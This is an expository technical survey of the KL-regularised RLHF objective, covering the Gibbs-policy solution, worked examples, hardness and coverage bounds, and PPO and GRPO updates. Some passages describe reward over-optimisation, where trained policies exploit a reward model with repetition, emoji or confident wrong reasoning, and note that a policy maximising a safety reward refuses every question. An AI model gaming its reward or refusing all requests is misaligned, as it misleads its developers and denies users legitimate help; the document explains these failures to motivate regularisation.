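# Approximating the KL-regularised policy improvement operator in reinforcement learning from human feedback

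## The KL-regularised objective and its exact solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model to produce responses that people prefer. Developers start with a model that already writes fluently and follows instructions. They collect human judgements on pairs of responses, fit a scoring function (the reward model) to those judgements, and then train the language model to score higher. They nearly always also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, usually by a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this penalty as the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026.

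The penalised problem has an exact solution, in which the starting model's probability for each response is multiplied by the exponential of the response's reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. The map from a reward and a starting model to this new distribution is the policy improvement operator. Nobody can apply it exactly to a language model, because the rescaling constant is a sum over every possible response, though theorists often assume they can. The training and sampling methods in use are different ways of approximating it.

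### From comparisons to a reward

Given a prompt x, a language model defines a probability π(y|x) for every possible response y. In reinforcement learning, such a conditional distribution is called a policy. The KL penalty measures how far the policy π is from a reference policy π0, which is usually the checkpoint produced by supervised fine-tuning.

The human data are comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. To turn these marks into numbers, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward r*(x,y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

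P(y1 beats y2 | x) = σ(r*(x,y1) − r*(x,y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Developers then fit the reward function r by maximum likelihood estimation, choosing the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. Usually, r is a language model that outputs a single number.

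Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. This is harmless, since the exact solution below does not depend on that constant either. The assumption that one true reward underlies everyone's choices is more problematic. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point to two well-known RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

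### Reward minus a penalty

With a learned reward in hand, the training problem is to find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π || π0),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses that π generates. The divergence KL(π || π0) is the average, over those same responses, of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)). Its unit with natural logarithms is the nat. It grows large when π often produces text that π0 would rarely produce. The coefficient β > 0 is a price: each nat of movement must earn at least β units of reward to be worth making. (Notation varies a good deal. Some papers write η for β, and others write η for 1/β.)

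One reason to penalise divergence from the reference policy is reward over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality it stands for falls. A reward model is accurate roughly where it has data, and its data consist mostly of responses from the reference policy or a similar one. Training for a higher score moves the policy into regions with few comparisons, where the reward model scores some responses too high and others too low. Optimisation then favours the responses scored too high. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate the effect with a pair of curves adapted from earlier work by Gao and colleagues, in which the learned reward and a "gold" reward rise together at first, and then the gold reward falls. The symptoms can be crude in practice. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language,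 large numbers of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but extremely wrong. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, add bold type and emoji that the reward model scores highly.

Korbak and colleagues give a different reason for the penalty, which would hold even for a perfect reward. Without a penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best response, or on several if they tie. A language model is supposed to represent a varied distribution of text, and this policy loses that variety. For example, Xiong and colleagues note that the policy that maximises a safety reward tends to decline every question. Korbak and colleagues partly concede that only the best output matters in translation or summarisation, but they reply that a full distribution also carries usable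 information about the model's uncertainty, and that the most probable output is often a poor one.

### Deriving the Gibbs policy

The solution takes a few lines of algebra. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Both terms of the objective are averages over responses from π, so they combine:

J(π) = E[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y))] = −β E[log( π(y) / (π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )].

The last expression looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) does not sum to one over all responses. It sums to

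Z = the average of exp(r(y)/β) under π0,

which goes by the names of normaliser and partition function. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the Gibbs policy:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now put Z π*(y) in place of the denominator. The constant log Z comes out of the average, and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*).

The term β log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are equal. So π* is the unique maximiser, and the maximum value is β log Z. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states the result in this form and calls the solution classical. Versions of it appeared in robotics and control well before language models.

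The identity gives more than the location of the optimum. Subtract the value of any other policy from the best value and the result is

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π || π*).

This equality is exact. A policy produced by a practical method falls short of the optimal objective value by β times its KL divergence from the Gibbs policy π*, regardless of why the two policies differ. Minimising that divergence is therefore equivalent to maximising the penalised reward.

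We can also test whether a policy is optimal without knowing Z. Taking logarithms of the Gibbs policy gives r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) = β log Z for every y. The left side is the reward minus the penalty for that response. At the optimum, this adjusted reward is the same for all responses to a prompt, so any spread in it indicates that the policy differs from π*. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds a training loss on this fact.

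### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the best response is also the least likely.

| Response | π0 | Reward | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.837 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.138 | 0.057 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.939 |

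At β = 1, the unnormalised weights are 0.90 × 1, 0.09 × 1.649 and 0.01 × 2.718, which sum to Z ≈ 1.076. The Gibbs policy barely differs from the reference, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, and expected reward rises from 0.055 to 0.094. At β = 0.1, the exponentials are 1, about 148 and about 22,026. Now Z ≈ 234.5, response C has 94% of the probability, and expected reward is 0.968. The KL divergence is KL(π* || π0) ≈ 4.22 nats, which multiplied by β gives a penalty of about 0.42 units of reward. Subtracting this penalty from the expected reward leaves a net value of 0.546, which equals β log Z, as expected.

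Response B has probability 0.09 under the reference policy. This rises to 0.138 at β = 1 but falls to 0.057 at β = 0.1, even though B's reward is nine times the reference average. Under the Gibbs formula, a response gains probability exactly when its reward exceeds β log Z. This threshold is 0.073 at β = 1 and 0.546 at β = 0.1, so a response with an above-average reward can still lose probability when the penalty is weak.

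We can check the identity for the loss on this example. A policy that always gives response C gets a reward of 1 and has a KL divergence of log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.61 nats from the reference. At β = 0.1 its value is 0.539, which is 0.006 below the optimum and matches 0.1 times its KL divergence from the Gibbs policy. At β = 1 the same policy has value −3.61 against an optimum of 0.07, so a policy that is close to optimal at one β can be far from optimal at another.

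As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response, the Gibbs policy returns to the reference, and β log Z approaches the reference policy's average reward. As β shrinks towards zero, π* concentrates on the response with the highest reward, and β log Z approaches that reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to π0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that even in this limit, a response with zero probability under π0 keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. When the reward has no upper bound, the limit need not exist. Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture of Gaussian clusters in the plane as the reference and the horizontal coordinate as the reward. As β goes to zero, the Gibbs distribution moves to the right without limit.

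For rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio π*(y)/π0(y) lies between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β). The proofs in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) rely on a bound of this kind. At β = 1 the upper limit is 2.7. At β = 0.1, the value Xiong and colleagues use in all their experiments, it is about 22,000, which makes the guarantee rather weak. The size of β is only meaningful relative to the scale of the rewards, though, since doubling both leaves π* unchanged.

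The example also shows over-optimisation. Suppose that response C has a true reward of 0 but the reward model mistakenly gives it 1. This mistake is plausible because only about 2% of response pairs drawn from the reference policy include C, so annotators seldom see it. The true expected reward is 0.045 under the reference policy. At β = 1 it rises to 0.069, because B gains probability along with C. At β = 0.1 it falls to 0.028, below its value under the reference policy, while the expected learned reward is 0.968. The Gibbs policy is the exact optimum for the wrong reward in both cases, and at β = 0.1 a less accurate approximation that stayed closer to π0 would have served users better.

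### The operator as an oracle

Xiong and colleagues analyse RLHF by assuming that the computation is already solved. They assume a policy improvement oracle, a subroutine that takes any reward function r and reference policy π0 and returns, for every prompt x, the policy that maximises E[r] − β KL(π || π0), which is proportional to π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). They call this oracle "information-theoretical", meaning that the analysis places no limit on computing time and counts only information, in this case the number of human comparisons. A theorem can then be solely about how much data a learner needs to come within some distance of the best policy.

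Rohatgi and Foster (2025) describe the wider practice in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, where an algorithm is oracle-efficient if it runs fast and provably works when it has access to the oracle. In much of reinforcement learning theory, the oracle is a regression routine, which deep learning can plausibly approximate on natural data. The guarantee is then about as good as the approximation. Rohatgi and Foster stress that oracle access is ultimately an assumption. Zhao and colleagues, who adopt the same policy improvement oracle to simplify their analysis, say that rejection sampling and related methods can approximate it efficiently in practice. Their theorems do not establish this, since it is an empirical claim about particular models and rewards.

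What the assumption buys is visible in the error formula that Xiong and colleagues derive. Let r* be the true reward, r̂ the learned one, and π̂ the policy that the oracle returns for r̂. With J measured by the true reward and π* now the Gibbs policy for r*, the shortfall is

J(π*) − J(π̂) = E under π* of (r* − r̂) + E under π̂ of (r̂ − r*) − β KL(π* || π̂),

averaged over prompts. The first average measures how far the learned reward underrates the responses of the best policy. The second measures how far it overrates the responses of the trained policy, which is over-optimisation in symbols, and it is hard to control because r̂ and π̂ both come from the same data. The KL term only reduces the shortfall. Nothing in the formula stands for a failure to optimise r̂, since the oracle has ruled that out. There is a further convenience in the definition. The class of policies that the analysis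 allows consists of exactly the Gibbs policies for the rewards under consideration, so the oracle's answer always belongs to it. A real network carries no such guarantee.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, when the reference policy covers the relevant responses well, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε samples to come within a small ε of the optimal penalised value. Earlier analyses gave 1/ε², the same rate as for problems without a penalty. The improvement comes from the curvature that the KL term adds. Without the penalty, an error of size δ in the reward can lower the value by an amount proportional to δ. The proof in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) shows that, with the penalty, the loss is at most an average of squared reward errors divided by β. Squared errors in regression shrink in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so the number of samples needed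 is of order 1/ε.

Wang and colleagues study a simple algorithm that, in each round, fits the reward by least squares and draws one response from the resulting Gibbs policy, with no bonus for exploring uncertain responses. Its total loss over T rounds grows only polylogarithmically in T, but the bound also contains the factor exp(2/β)/β, which is about 7 at β = 1 and about 5 billion at β = 0.1. Wang and colleagues note that explicit exploration gives the better bound when the penalty is weak. A favourable rate in ε or T, even when oracle calls are not counted, is therefore weak evidence about training at the penalty strengths that practitioners choose.

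### Finding the target, then fitting a model to it

The exponential reweighting is older than RLHF. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) used it to train simulated robots, and traces the underlying idea to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997. The idea is to treat success as already observed, with a likelihood proportional to the exponential of the reward, and to infer which actions probably led to it. The algorithm alternates between two steps. The E-step multiplies the current policy's action probabilities by the exponential of estimated value. The M-step trains a neural network on the reweighted actions by ordinary supervised learning. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found a fixed KL penalty hard to choose, because the scales of reward and KL are arbitrary relative to each other. They set a limit on the KL instead, and the algorithm computes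 the matching temperature from that limit. Their reference is the current policy, so it changes each round, whereas π0 in the objective above stays fixed.

Korbak and colleagues applied this reading to language models. They treat π0 as a Bayesian prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the Gibbs policy as the posterior. Maximising J is then variational inference, which searches a family of tractable distributions for the one closest to a posterior. They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the problem, because maximising reward without the divergence leads to collapse, while methods outside reinforcement learning that minimise other divergences from a target work well.

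It is debatable how literally to take the Bayesian interpretation. No observed data has probability exp(r/β), and Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, note that most rewards are hard to interpret as probabilities. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) more cautiously describes a generalised Bayes update with a pseudo-likelihood. This description leaves the algebra unchanged, and the paper applies it equally to rewards from human preferences and rewards from automatic answer-checking. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their view offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

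The exact solution remains useful because it separates defining a target distribution from approximating it. If the reward model is bad, π* is the wrong target, and better optimisation can't fix that. Even with a good reward model, training may produce a policy π far from π*, which leaves the objective β KL(π || π*) below its maximum.

Ghosh and colleagues use this split to describe policy training in general. An improvement operator maps a policy to a better one, whether or not any network can represent the result. A projection operator then finds the closest policy that the network can represent. They prove that reweighting a policy by any positive, increasing function of the return, such as the exponential, never lowers the expected return. Projection has no such guarantee and can undo the whole gain, so a better target can lead to a worse trained policy. In a small four-room grid world,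 they tried a more aggressive reweighting, by powers of the return. With the usual KL projection, training was faster at first but settled on an inferior policy. With a divergence matched to the reweighting, training was fast and reached the best policy.

The three responses can illustrate a lossy projection. Suppose that the network cannot distinguish B from C and has to keep their probabilities in the reference ratio of nine to one. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy has an expected reward of 0.968 and a value of 0.546. The network's best policy gives A a probability of about 0.035, B about 0.868 and C about 0.096, with an expected reward of 0.53 and a value of 0.323. The loss in value from projection is 0.22, which equals β times the divergence of 2.2 nats between the two policies. Neither more data nor longer training would remove this loss.

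Methods also differ in how they measure closeness to π*. The objective uses KL(π || π*), an average over the trained model's own responses. It penalises probability placed where π* has little, but the model can concentrate on one cluster of good responses and neglect others. Supervised training on samples from π* instead minimises KL(π* || π), which penalises the model for leaving out anything that π* produces. Both have the same minimiser if the network can represent π* exactly. Otherwise the minimisers differ, though sometimes only slightly. The network that confuses B with C reaches a value of 0.321 under the supervised criterion, against 0.323 under the original objective. Zhang fits the model by least squares on log(π/π*), which also agrees with the original objective when the network can represent π*, but may give a different policy when it cannot.

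## Why the exact solution is out of reach for a language model

In the three-response example, anyone can add up Z by hand. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^200 = 10^1000 possible responses of 200 tokens, and the normaliser

Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

has a term for each of them, as well as for every shorter and longer response. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish with a tiny probability under π0, so it is tempting to leave them out. But a small π0(y) does not guarantee a small term, because exp(r(y)/β) can be large enough to compensate. At β = 0.1, response C had 1% of the reference probability and supplied 94% of Z.

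Since Z is an average under π0, we can also estimate it by drawing responses from the reference and averaging exp(r/β). The estimate is unbiased, but it converges slowly for the same reason. In the example, 50 draws miss C with probability 0.61, and the estimate then averages about 14, against a true value of 234.5. Even with only three possible responses, bringing the standard error down to 10% of Z takes about 8,700 draws.

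Scoring a given response takes comparatively little computation, since π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) requires one pass through the reference model and one through the reward model. We can also compute the exact ratio of two responses' probabilities under π*, because Z cancels. But to sample from π*, we have to generate each response with probability proportional to this product, without a list of all possible responses.

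### The next token depends on every continuation

Sampling from π0 is easy because the model generates one token at a time. Each step normalises only over the vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 200-token response needs 200 sums of 100,000 terms. If we had the next-token probabilities of π*, sampling from it would be just as easy.

We can write these probabilities down. For a prefix s, let W(s) be the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the complete responses y that π0 generates when it continues from s. The total probability that π* gives to responses beginning with s is then π0(s) W(s) / Z. Divide this quantity for s followed by a token a by the same quantity for s alone, and the result is

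π*(a | s) = π0(a | s) W(sa) / W(s).

The function W obeys a recursion. For a complete response W(y) = exp(r(y)/β), and for any shorter prefix

W(s) = Σ π0(a | s) W(sa), summed over the vocabulary.

At the empty prefix, W equals Z. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) treats W as the ideal value function for steering generation, but notes that evaluating it is typically intractable too. Choosing the first token alone requires W for each of 100,000 candidates, and each value is an average over 10^995 continuations. The chain rule therefore replaces one intractable sum with many, and the first of them are almost as large as the original.

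Average reward is a poor substitute for W. Suppose that responses A and C begin with the same word and B begins with another. Under the reference, the average reward is 0.011 after the shared word and 0.5 after B's word. At β = 0.1, though, W is 243 after the shared word and 148 after B's, and π* chooses the shared word 94% of the time. Nearly all of the 243 comes from C, which the reference produces in only one of every 91 continuations of the shared word. Replacing W with exp(average reward/β) would lower the shared word's probability to 7%.

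The recursion can be fast for finite-state Markov models, which Pachet and Roy (2026) contrast with language models in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*. In a Markov model, a bounded state summarises everything about the past that matters, so all prefixes that lead to the same state share their continuations. Dynamic programming can then compute each sum once and reuse it, provided that the constraint or reward also needs only a bounded memory. A language model's next-token distribution can depend on the entire prefix, so prefixes can't be merged in this way. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) points out that even the probability that a text of fixed length ends in "love" is a sum over exponentially many sequences.

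Pachet and Roy prove that no general shortcut is likely to exist. They take a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and build a model that writes m random bits. If the bits satisfy the formula, the model stops. Otherwise it writes one more symbol and then stops. Each next-token probability is quick to compute, since checking one assignment is easy. But the probability of stopping early equals the fraction of all 2^m assignments that satisfy the formula. Computing this fraction exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any such formula, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Their interest is in constraints such as metre and rhyme, but the result carries over to our problem. Give a reward of 1 for stopping early and 0 otherwise, and

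Z = 1 + (exp(1/β) − 1) × (fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula).

Anyone who could compute Z exactly could therefore count the solutions.

At a moderate β, ordinary sampling would estimate this Z well enough, but when β is small, approximate sampling is hard too. At β = 1/m, which is 0.01 for 100 variables, the factor exp(1/β) = e^m outweighs the 2^m assignments, so even a single satisfying assignment gets almost all the probability under π*. An approximate sampler would then find a solution to any formula that has one.

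Training a network to output π*(a | s) directly would avoid the sums, but for some distributions no efficient network can do this, however it is trained. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) shows this. Every distribution factors into next-token probabilities by the chain rule, but the chain rule does not determine how much computation it takes to sample from them. The paper's example is a number followed by its prime factors. A program can easily generate such strings by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right, with no memory beyond the text so far, must write the number first and then factor it.

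A reward can produce this target from a trivial reference. Let π0 write three random numbers, and let the reward be 1 when the second and third are primes whose product is the first, and 0 otherwise. Both the reference and the reward are easy to compute. But for small enough β, π* puts almost all its probability on correct factorisations, and no efficient left-to-right model can come close to it unless factoring is easy. The loss from projection can therefore also have a computational cause. The difficulty depends on the order of writing, since a model that writes the factors first only has to multiply them.

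### Coverage and the hidden response

These constructions are all cases where good responses are extremely rare under the reference. The coverage coefficient measures this rarity:

C = the largest value of π*(y|x) / π0(y|x).

In the running example at β = 0.1, the largest ratio is 0.939/0.01, or about 94, for response C. At β = 1 it is only 2.5. For rewards between 0 and Rmax, this ratio is at most exp(Rmax/β). The example stays far below that bound at β = 0.1 because Z is large.

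Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that a broad class of learning algorithms cannot avoid paying for coverage. They count two kinds of query separately. A reward query asks for the reward of one response, and stands for a human label or a check by a verifier. A sampling query draws one response. The policies in question are the Gibbs policies for rewards that are linear in d numerical features of the response, with a vector θ of weights. A weak sampling query returns a response from π0 along with its features. In a strong query, the algorithm names any θ and receives a response from the corresponding Gibbs policy. Even with strong queries, the number needed to learn a near-optimal policy grows at least like

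min{C, exp(Rmax/β)},

unless the algorithm requests rewards for a constant fraction of all possible responses. The full theorem is slightly weaker than this headline. For rewards between 0 and 1, its second term is exp(1/(2β)), about 148 at β = 0.1, and the bound takes this simple form only when d is at least 1/β³.

The proof hides one good response. There is a single prompt and a long list of possible responses, but the reference produces only two of them: a null response almost always, and a response y* with a small probability q. The reward is 1 for y* and 0 for everything else. The algorithm knows the list but not which entry is y*, and it has three options:

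- It can request rewards for entries on the list, which takes a number of reward queries proportional to the list's length.
- It can draw from π0 until y* appears, which takes about 1/q draws.
- It can try different values of θ in strong queries, hoping that one of them favours y*. But the features of y* point in a random direction in d dimensions, and a guessed direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to it. The chance of a useful guess falls exponentially with d.

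Until y* appears, every sampling query returns the null response and every reward query returns 0, so the algorithm learns almost nothing from failed queries.

A strong query in effect lets the algorithm apply the policy improvement operator directly, at least for linear rewards. The bound still holds because the algorithm is not given the reward to apply the operator to. Suppose instead that a developer already has the reward model but can find responses only by drawing from π0. The developer again needs about 1/q draws, for the simpler reason that they have to see y* before returning it. This situation is closer to the problem of approximating the operator.

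Reward data need not grow in the same way. Foster and colleagues propose SpannerSampling, an algorithm that draws many pairs of responses from π0 but requests rewards only when the difference between a pair's features points in a direction that earlier pairs have left uncertain. In the hidden-response problem, two null responses have identical features, so the algorithm can discard thousands of such pairs without requesting a label. It requests one when y* first appears. The number of reward queries is polynomial in d and 1/β, grows like 1/ε for a small error ε, and does not depend on C. The number of sampling queries is proportional to C times a polynomial in the same quantities, so the lower bound is tight up to those factors.

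Sample-complexity theorems that take the operator as given can therefore leave out most of the computation required. Keeping the number of labels low also requires choosing carefully which responses to label. Online direct preference optimisation repeatedly trains the policy on preferences between its own samples, so it requests labels for whatever the current policy produces. In the worst case, poor coverage then increases the number of labels it needs as well as the amount of computation.

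Foster and colleagues also consider algorithms that collect reward data only on responses drawn from Gibbs policies with linear rewards. They show that no such algorithm can both use few labels and run in time polynomial in d and exp(1/β), assuming the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard logical formulas are to solve. The result does not apply to SpannerSampling because it sets uncertain rewards to zero before reweighting, which takes its policies outside the linear class.

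### Bounds that grow with length

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) studies how much computation it takes to sample from the target in T steps, where a step may be a token or a whole sentence. The sampler can draw next steps from the reference after any prefix s and look up V(s), an estimate of W(s). It can output a response only after visiting every prefix of that response. The estimate is correct for complete responses and changes by at most a factor of L from one step to the next, but may otherwise be useless.

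Zhu and Lu prove that, under these rules, any sampler whose output distribution is always within total variation distance 1/3 of the target has a worst-case running time at least of order L^(2T/3). Being within this distance means that the probabilities the two distributions give to any event differ by at most 1/3. For L = 2 and T = 100 steps, L^(2T/3) is about 10^20.

The hard case is again a search for something hidden, here the opening of a response. Every prefix has L possible next steps, all equally likely under the reference. After one particular opening, which takes up two-thirds of the full length T, V rises by a factor of L at each step, while after any other opening it falls by the same factor. V is constant during the opening itself, so it cannot guide the search. Very few responses begin with the special opening, but their weights are so large that together they hold just over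 half of the target probability. An accurate sampler must therefore often find this opening among L^(2T/3) candidates.

The second bound covers estimates that are roughly right. V has Bellman error ε if, at every prefix, V(s) and the reference average of V one step later differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε. The exact W satisfies its recursion, so it has ε = 0. With error ε, the worst-case time is still at least of order (1 + ε)^(2T/3). An error of 10% gives a factor of about 575 over 100 steps and about 4 × 10^27 over 1,000 steps. Once ε is as small as 1/T, the bound no longer grows with T, and polynomial-time samplers exist.

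The published proof of the second bound uses a tree with 1 + ε branches at each step, which makes sense only if ε is a whole number. The same argument works for small ε in a binary tree if the special opening depends only on its first k bits, with 2^k close to (1 + ε)^(2T/3).

The exponential growth in T is closely related to the bound of Foster and colleagues, although that bound does not explicitly include length. In the hidden-opening problem, the coverage coefficient is about half of L^(2T/3), so the running time again grows in proportion to coverage. The largest final weight is L^(2T/3) times the smallest. If these weights are exp(r/β), the range of the reward divided by β must grow in proportion to T. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β fixed at 0.1, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest is at most about 22,000 at any length. The running time becomes exponential in length only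 when rewards accumulate over the response or β shrinks as responses get longer.

### When the reference covers good responses

All of these lower bounds are about the worst case, with a reference and a reward built to be difficult. A reference model that already produces good responses fairly often makes approximation affordable. Suppose that the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and that the reference is correct with probability p. Then

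C = exp(1/β) / (1 + p (exp(1/β) − 1)),

which is never more than 1/p. If 5% of reference responses are correct, C is at most 20. It does not matter that each individual wording may have a probability of 10^−100, because only the total probability of correct responses enters the formula.

When correct responses are very rare, the KL penalty limits C instead. At p = one in a million and β = 0.1, C is about 21,500, well short of a million, because the exact Gibbs policy π* is itself correct only 2% of the time. It is so rarely correct since always answering correctly would incur a KL penalty of 1.38 to gain a reward of 1. Even an excellent approximation to π* could therefore fail at the task.

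Foster and colleagues cite several studies of repeated sampling as evidence that pretrained models have good coverage on tasks of interest. Their coefficient is a maximum over prompts as well as responses, so one prompt with very poor coverage can make it very large even when typical prompts require little compute. They also assume less access than developers have, because their algorithm has access to features of sampled responses but not log-probabilities. They leave open whether a similar bound holds when an algorithm has access to both samples and log-probabilities. Pachet and Roy's construction suggests that such access would not remove the difficulty in general, because every next-token probability in their model is available and easy to compute.

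The form of the reward can matter as much as the reference. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (2026) studies the same exponential reweighting for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in stages. Exact reweighting is intractable in general even for a reward that falls with the square of a single coordinate, but an efficient algorithm exists for rewards that rise with the squares of a few coordinates. No comparably precise result is known for neural reward models that score text.

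Coverage can also be much better token by token than over whole responses. If π* doubles the probability of each of 200 tokens, the ratio for the whole response is 2^200, or about 10^60, even though each token's ratio is only 2. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a sampler with the exact W avoids this factor, because it needs time proportional to the length times the largest ratio for a single token. Foster and colleagues obtain a similar improvement without access to W, but must assume that the next-token probabilities of π* follow a linear model in known features. This assumption can fail even when the reward is a sum of linear terms, one for each token, because W averages an exponential over all continuations and need not keep the linear form.

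## Policy gradients and Q-learning on the penalised reward

Policy-gradient methods never need the value of Z, because Z does not depend on the policy. Since J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*), any change to the policy that raises the penalised reward also brings the policy closer to π*.

The gradient shows how this works. Fix a prompt and write u(y) = log(π(y)/π0(y)) for the log-ratio of a response. Differentiating J with respect to the policy's parameters gives

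∇J = E[(r(y) − β u(y)) ∇log π(y)], with y drawn from π.

The policy gradient update raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its penalised reward r − βu. Adding a constant to every penalised reward does not change the expected update, because E[∇log π] is the gradient of the total probability, which is always one. The penalised reward equals β log Z − β log(π/π*), so the unknown β log Z is such a constant and does not affect the expected update.

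For the same reason, an algorithm can subtract a baseline to reduce noise. The natural choice is the policy's average penalised reward, J(π), which rises towards β log Z as training succeeds. The algorithm then estimates an ordinary average under π instead of an average of exponentials under π0.

### One PPO update

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the classic algorithm for maximising the penalised reward. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) describe a typical version in full in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*. Each update starts with a batch of prompts, 192 in their experiments. The current policy generates a response to each prompt, and the reward model scores the complete responses.

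PPO then assigns a reward to every token. A token a that follows the prefix s receives −β log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)), and the last token also receives the reward model's score. By the chain rule, these token rewards add up to r(y) − β u(y).

A value network V(s), usually an extra output on the language model, predicts the total of the token rewards still to come after s. Comparing successive predictions gives an error for each token:

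δ_t = reward of token t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

The error is positive when the token turned out better than V predicted. The token's advantage combines its own error with later ones:

Â_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the reward collected from token t onwards minus V(s_t). This estimate is unbiased but noisy. At λ = 0 the advantage relies on the next prediction, which reduces the noise but adds any error in V to the estimate. Brown and colleagues use λ = 0.95.

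Sampling is expensive, so PPO makes several passes over each batch, four in this case. After the first step, the samples no longer come from the policy in training. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s), where π_old is the policy that wrote the batch, and maximises

min(ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â).

With ε = 0.2, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative. Meanwhile, the value network learns to predict the penalised rewards by minimising squared error. PPO then discards the batch and samples a new one.

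Clipping keeps each update close to the previous policy, but the policy could still drift arbitrarily far over hundreds of updates, so the KL penalty is needed to keep it close to π0.

For the exact Gibbs policy, V(s) equals β log W(s), where W(s) is the intractable average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's continuations from s. PPO's value network has a target that is easier to estimate, the current policy's expected penalised return, because every batch contains samples of that return.

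### Replacing the value network with a group average

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with its DeepSeekMath model, doesn't use a value network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt from the policy, and the advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's average. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so GRPO doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a response. If all responses in a group have the same reward, their advantages are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the gradient for that prompt.

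The original GRPO algorithm also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, while the version in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) only subtracts the average. This difference matters because of where GRPO applies the penalty. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward and normalises the result, whereas GRPO normalises the reward alone and adds the penalty as a separate loss.

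Dividing only the reward by a standard deviation σ has the same effect on the target as multiplying β by σ. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Then σ is 0.5 on a prompt the policy answers correctly half the time, and 0.22 on one it answers correctly 5% of the time. A nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.05 on the first prompt and 0.022 on the second, so the penalty is weakest on prompts the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

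### Learning only from the policy's own responses

PPO and GRPO can reinforce a good response only after the policy has produced it. Responses A, B and C from before have reference probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, with β = 0.1. If the policy has one adjustable score per response, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, then when training starts at π0 the expected gradient on each score is the response's probability times its advantage. This is −0.050 for A, 0.040 for B and 0.009 for C. B's score initially rises about four times as fast as C's, although π* gives B less probability than π0 does.

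With exact gradients, the growing penalty on B would correct this, but with sampled gradients the policy may settle on A and B before it ever produces C. The best policy that produces only A and B gives B a probability of about 94% and has a value of 0.266, compared with 0.546 for the optimal policy. A and B have equal penalised rewards under this policy, so nothing in the samples distinguishes it from the optimal one.

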